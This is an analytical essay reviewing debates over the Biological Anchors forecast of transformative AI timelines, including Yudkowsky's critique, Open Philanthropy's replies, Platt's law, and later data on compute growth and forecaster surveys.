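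Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered for Open Philanthropy that Cotra had allowed for this. By the time her route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody may have succeeded by that route or any cheaper one. The date is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI will probably arrive by then and may well arrive earlier. Cotra still treated her median as a central estimate, because a shortage of training data, the need for safety testing, or other things could cause delays. She expected the model to be too optimistic about 2025 and too pessimistic about 2075. Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade.

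This kind of upper bound is useful only if the route works, and Yudkowsky had already said it probably wouldn't. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not exist yet. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact design to be enough either, but he thought something fairly close to it, with decades of further work, was a strong contender.

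In the dialogue, "OpenPhil" points out that if the route might fail, as Yudkowsky suspects, the estimate can't also be a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the anchors are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The second is that Cotra's dates look too late given his own picture of AI. The second claim needs its own support, and Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky hadn't really argued for it.

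### Old methods with more computation

If the computation required halves every two and a half years, it halves four times in a decade, so a ten-year-old method should match a new one by using 16 times as much computation. Yudkowsky applied this to AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional Go player in 2016. On his reading of the model, a program limited to the technology of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation.

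Yudkowsky found this hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 had barely begun to train networks with many layers and had no standard way to turn more computation into better results. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Today a team with that much computing power would probably train one bigger model.

Cotra replied in a comment that she defines a given year's computation requirement by imagining a team about as large and good as AlphaGo's that starts work that year, with two to five years and as much computation as its budget will buy. The requirement is the computation this team would buy under the cheapest plan that works. The team is not limited to methods already published, so one starting in 2006 could invent new methods along the way. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early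 with significantly more computation, but was not sure how much more. Her definition answers Yudkowsky's example, but it also makes the halving time hard to check, because nobody can observe what an imaginary team would have invented.

Chess is easier to test, because the old programs still run. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed running old and new programs on old and new hardware. The programmer Hippke had already tried a modern program on old machines, and then tried an old program on modern machines in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke 2021). In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano interpreted the results using Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, as his benchmark. By his reading, a modern program could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the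 computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important. But for matching the programs of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware.

Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that this is the usual pattern. Each algorithm improves with more computation up to a point, and new algorithms largely move that point further out. Overall progress can then be smooth even though no single old method would scale very far. Xu's account assumes that the trend stays smooth across very different algorithms, and Vanessa Kosoy asked why it should.

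Kokotajlo wanted to keep Cotra's framework but drop her anchors. He entered his own probabilities for how much computation AGI would need, partly informed by the anchors, and thought 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would probably be enough. A commenter replied that this does not answer the hardest part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the forecaster still needs evidence about how much computation AGI takes. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* later used a similar structure but estimated the requirement from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a system's performance and the computation and data used to train it.

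### The error in the growth rate

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared the forecast with what had happened since 2020. The key quantity is effective compute, the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. The comparison comes from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI to assess a later model of Davidson's.

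Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. The forecasts projected that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. The forecasts were fairly close on spending and chip prices, but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. A gain of 3.0 times a year would halve the computation needed about every seven and a half months, so even the paper's original rate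 would have been too slow. Alexander explains that algorithms improve faster at the frontier than on an easy task like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found the obvious gains.

The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁵. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, which gives a date of 2042. At 10.7 times a year it takes about 12 years, which gives 2032. (Cotra's median is later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow down.) An error in the anchors matters less, because even if the true requirement were 1,000 times higher, the date would be only about five years later at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Alexander adds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model,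 it predicted AGI in 2030.

That date is close to many current forecasts, but transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so the date can't yet be confirmed. The 3.0 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress by close to a factor of ten. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. If the gains depend on scale, hardware and algorithms are not fully separate factors, and a forecaster can't simply multiply them together.

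### How the objections have held up

Yudkowsky correctly identified the model's weakest point. Its biggest known error concerned the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph. But people later measured that growth well enough to improve the forecast. Computation has also driven much of the progress since 2020, which is consistent with Shulman's argument.

The corrected rate also strengthens his AlphaGo example. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0 a year, ten years of progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 59,000, so 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation would have been far too little with 2006 algorithms. This assumes that algorithms improved as fast between 2006 and 2016 as they have recently, which nobody has shown.

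Yudkowsky was also right that the model's timelines were too long, at least judging by how the forecasts have moved. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* changed Cotra's inputs, for example by assuming faster algorithmic progress, and put the most likely period for transformative AI at 2025 to 2040. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 the same year, partly because she had decided AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to count as transformative. In 2023 Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and his median moved from 2053 to 2043.

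The reason Yudkowsky gave has less support. He expected people to find a different route before Cotra's succeeded, but Alexander sees no new paradigm so far. Deep learning advanced faster than she had assumed. The closest candidate for a new paradigm appeared around 2024, when developers began having models use much more computation while answering a question, but Alexander considers this change too small to count. Yudkowsky had said, however, that even a fairly small shift within deep learning could upset Cotra's calculation.

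Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would level off near GPT-4 looks broadly wrong, since today's models are far more capable. The literal claim remains untested, because developers have changed both the design and the training, and nobody has trained the original design at the size of a brain. Karnofsky's guess that something fairly close to the original design would keep improving has held up better.

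Yudkowsky also doubted that mixture-of-experts would succeed. This technique saves computation by dividing a network into parts and using only some of them at a time. It has since become common in large models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. Yudkowsky had said that if he was wrong about mixture-of-experts, its success would be a good example of how new knowledge makes AI cheaper to build.

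## Whether the record of past AI forecasts discredits new ones

Much of Yudkowsky's essay is about track records rather than computation. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast and covers two more biological forecasts before Cotra's, so that her report looks like the latest in a line of failures. Yudkowsky is arguing from a reference class here, though he attacks other people in the same essay for misusing reference classes.

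### Three earlier forecasts

In *Mind Children*, Moravec used the retina to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected when computers would match it. Yudkowsky reads him as predicting AGI in about 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by then, but AGI had not arrived. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The third forecast, from around 2006, is the estimate of 10⁴³ operations for evolution.

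According to Yudkowsky, each new forecaster thinks the previous one's only mistake was picking the wrong biological quantity. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain, another forecaster the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky grants that the failure of an old argument does not by itself refute a new one. He thinks it matters here because Cotra repeats the underlying mistake of assuming that engineers will use computation much as biology does.

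The record provides less evidence than it seems to. Kurzweil's date was still two years away when Yudkowsky wrote, and the third forecaster gave no date. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky suspected that this person had meant 10⁴³ as an upper limit. The remaining forecast was Moravec's, and readers disagreed about what he had predicted.

Gwern, a LessWrong writer, pointed out that Moravec expected brain-level computing for $1,000 only in the 2020s, and never said how long researchers would then need to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that this might be Moravec's view from 1998, after he had watched his earlier date become less likely for ten years. Christiano therefore went back to the 1988 book, which predicts human-level computing power in a $10 million machine before 2010 and in a $1,000 machine by 2030. He took the forecast to be somewhere between those dates,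 with wide margins. Another commenter had found the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which gives 2028, so if that was Moravec's forecast, it hasn't failed yet.

Karnofsky was willing to defend even Moravec's forecast that advanced AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He compared it with what he took to be most people's view, that such AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. His own median was about 2060, and measured against that date, he found Moravec's guess impressive for a technology with no roadmap. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Karnofsky did, so by his estimate Moravec was even closer.

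### Platt's law

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a rule he credits to Charles Platt, that any forecast of human-level AI will put it thirty years after the forecast is made. The novelist Vernor Vinge cited the rule in a 1993 speech for NASA, and in the speech's abstract he predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspects that people choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will produce the same figure. His imaginary "OpenPhil" replies that a sound method could give 2050 whenever anyone tried it, and that Cotra's does give 2050 when applied to earlier years. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have got that result at the time, without hindsight.

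Matthew Barnett plotted Platt's law against past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts and judged it "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a law half meant as a joke. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought a line fitted to the data would have predicted a later date than Cotra's. A commenter then fitted a line and did get a later date, but a few very distant predictions had a large effect on the line. When the commenter dropped every date after 2100, an admittedly arbitrary cutoff, the law fitted fairly well, and the median forecast was 25 years away. Another reader looked only at predictions since 1994 and found a median of about 35 years.

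Forecasters tend to say "a few decades", but this is an error only if the dates turn out wrong. Someone who said "thirty years" in 2005 was predicting 2035, and nobody knows yet whether that was a bad guess. Karnofsky argued that "a few decades" had been a good answer for decades if his own timelines were right, and even more so if Yudkowsky's were.

The law could still be a sign of bias. If forecasters were tracking a real date, the gap should shrink as the date approaches. Kokotajlo read Yudkowsky as arguing that unnoticed biases had guided Cotra's choice of inputs, and he thought this would be less believable if the typical gap were ten or sixty years instead of thirty. Adam Shimi, another commenter, thought the essay's main arguments would survive without the law. Karnofsky said that people who had studied Cotra's report reached very different medians, 40 years in his case and 15 or less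 for several others. This shows that the model can produce estimates other than thirty years, but it also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the inputs are easy to adjust.

### Compared with what?

Christiano objected that a method's record means little until someone compares it with another method's. Forecasts like Moravec's seemed to him to have done well compared with the alternatives, and he invited anyone to name an approach that had done better. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the essay does point towards an alternative, though not very successfully. The good forecasters he had talked to did complicated things they could not fully explain, but he had still learned from them when they said that a method doesn't work. Christiano accepted that a critic can prefer an approach without being able to describe it. But the essay's subtitle calls biological forecasting "the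 trick that never works", and he thought such a historical claim needed historical evidence.

He also remarked that Moravec's view looked more reasonable than Yudkowsky's own view ten years later. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic estimate for a "seed AI transcendence", in which an AI improves itself far past human level, was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He also owned a T-shirt painted with "Singularity 2005". The essay mentions the 1999 forecast only because Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought it should. Yudkowsky refuses to use the forecast as evidence that timelines are hard to predict. He finds it distasteful when people get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better, and he considers the argument invalid.

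Others were more willing to hold past forecasts against new ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post, describes Yudkowsky's career as guided at each stage by some dramatic and confident belief about technology, with the older beliefs now shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky's defence is that he now makes a different argument from the one he made at nineteen. Cotra could likewise say that her argument is different from Moravec's. In both cases, the reader has to check whether the new argument repeats the old mistake, which a count of past failures cannot show.

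### Humbali and the widest curve

Yudkowsky attributes the use of reference classes he attacks to an invented character named Humbali, who argues for humility and the outside view. In 1988, Humbali treats Moravec's forecast date of 2010 as a base rate and tells anyone unsure of their own model to move towards it. He later does the same with the estimate of 10⁴³ operations, and finally with Cotra's forecast date of 2050. Yudkowsky replies that a base rate has to come from similar cases, and that evolution producing a brain is too unlike engineers building an AI.

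Humbali then offers what he takes to be a mathematical proof. The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is. Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050, so his distribution puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra's does and has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should spread his distribution out, which would make his median later. Yudkowsky stops the dialogue there and asks readers to find the flaw themselves.

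His own answer is to imagine a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years from now. This forecaster reasons that our species has gone about 50,000 years without building AGI, and so will probably take about that long again. One simple rule that gives this median is

chance of AGI within the next *s* years = *s* / (50,000 + *s*),

which is nearly what Laplace's rule gives after 50,000 yearly failures. The distribution is enormously spread out. But it gives only 1,000/51,000, or about 2%, to the next thousand years, and about 0.06% to the next thirty. Humbali has to admit that someone this sure AGI won't arrive in the next millennium is overconfident. High entropy over dates can therefore go with near certainty about the question people care about.

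Humbali retreats to saying that a median of thirty years is as uncertain as anybody could reasonably be, since a later or earlier median would be too confident. By now he is just defending his own opinion. When Yudkowsky asks whose views to move towards, Humbali rejects a poll of everyone on Earth and proposes the people he spends time with.

One reader noticed that more entropy can even mean earlier dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the 2030s, 20% to the 2040s and 70% to the 2050s. Spreading the probability evenly over the three decades maximizes the entropy and moves the median from the 2050s to the 2040s.

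Several readers answered that a forecaster's probability distribution already accounts for their doubt, so the thought "I might be wrong" is not new evidence and shouldn't change it. If the forecaster discovers a mistake, such as a false step in the model, they should move the distribution back towards what they believed before relying on that step. Another reader added that if the mistake was a missing hypothesis, the forecaster should ask what the missing hypotheses probably have in common.

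These answers are compatible with a sensible version of Humbali's advice. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, but she has not yet allowed for a 30% chance that the model is worthless. If she falls back on Davidson's 8% in that case, her overall estimate drops to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 8%, or about 44%, so the doubt lengthens her timelines. With a fallback of 80%, the same doubt would raise her estimate to 66%. Whether doubt lengthens or shortens her timelines therefore depends on the fallback, which needs its own justification. Yudkowsky makes this sort of correction himself, using his own record as a base rate. He pushes his dates back a little because events have tended to arrive later than he guessed.

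Yudkowsky says that Open Philanthropy does not argue like Humbali, and that he had in mind an effective altruist he had met when he wrote the part. Karnofsky agreed with much of Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that Cotra's report contains no positive argument for someone who expects AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology to change their mind. He still thought short timelines carried a burden of proof, and that nobody had made a strong enough case for them.

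### The dispute reopens in December 2025

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked insiders to correct his account of the funder's history. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford, had held bad timelines and underestimated the risk of AI destroying humanity, and that these beliefs had determined what got funded. He recalled staff telling him that the funder would judge his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by the view that Cotra's report represented. Evidence that staff could voice other opinions would not change his mind. He wanted to know whether anyone with a median timeline under thirty years had steered substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the discussion, he said his 2021 critique was clearly correct in retrospect and had had roughly no effect.

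A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, replied to the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The researcher agreed that a thirty-year median was a fair summary of the funder's view around 2020, but thought it had made little difference to technical grants. The reason given was that people have more influence if AGI comes soon, so they usually plan for short timelines even when they think long ones are likelier. Another respondent had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at short timelines. Years earlier, a commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* had described the same habit, and said they often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained.

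The evidence on publicity was more favourable to Yudkowsky. One person remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared drawing others into building AI. Evidently, at least some people near the funder held shorter timelines but kept quiet about them.

More exact evidence about Oxford comes from an exercise that the philosopher Toby Ord ran at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, in which eight people plotted their beliefs without seeing each other's. Their medians for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, only 17 years after the exercise, which contradicts both Yudkowsky's description of Oxford and Platt's law. However, eight colleagues are a small sample, and the exercise does not show who influenced grants.

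It is also unclear whether the critique "proved right". One commenter objected that nobody can call the timelines bad before AGI arrives. Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which requires explosive growth, and that his own median for this was still around 2045. Later data showed that her growth rates were far too low, but this does not mean her date was wrong.

Respondents also judged Yudkowsky by his own forecasts. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes him as not totally serious, and Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. But in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which one respondent took to imply a median of about 2028. The respondent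 thought that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecasts will look worse than Cotra's stated one.

Cotra also did well in at least one comparison of the kind Christiano had asked for. In 2020 she projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Spending passed $100 million years before 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that the forecasters had leaned towards what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. The respondent who raised the comparison replied that such a bias would have made them expect faster progress.

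Yudkowsky's main answer was that saying "I don't know" is better than publishing a model built on false premises. He said he had called Cotra's timelines too long only because people insisted that he name a direction. His point is fair as a guide to what to believe, but a funder has to decide what to do, and the former researcher noted that inaction is a choice too. Yudkowsky had given more usable advice in the 2021 essay, where he told people without special knowledge to adopt a policy that would work with no more than two years' warning. A funder could follow that advice without a median forecast, but would still have to decide how much to spend on projects that take ten years to produce results.

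### "A few decades" in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows whether forecasters still give the old answer. In April and May the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree on this before 2100. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, 24 years after the survey, and the superforecasters' was 2047, 21 years after it.

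Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the date around 2057, or 31 years away. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the result almost exactly matches Platt's law.

Forecasters who publish their own timelines have been less steady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks a group who mostly moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024 and to later ones in 2025. Everyone in the group who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. These shifts do not fit the claim that forecasters always put AGI thirty years away, but the reversals suggest that recent news strongly influences them.

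Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that anyone whose model can produce a median year should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for some, including one about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
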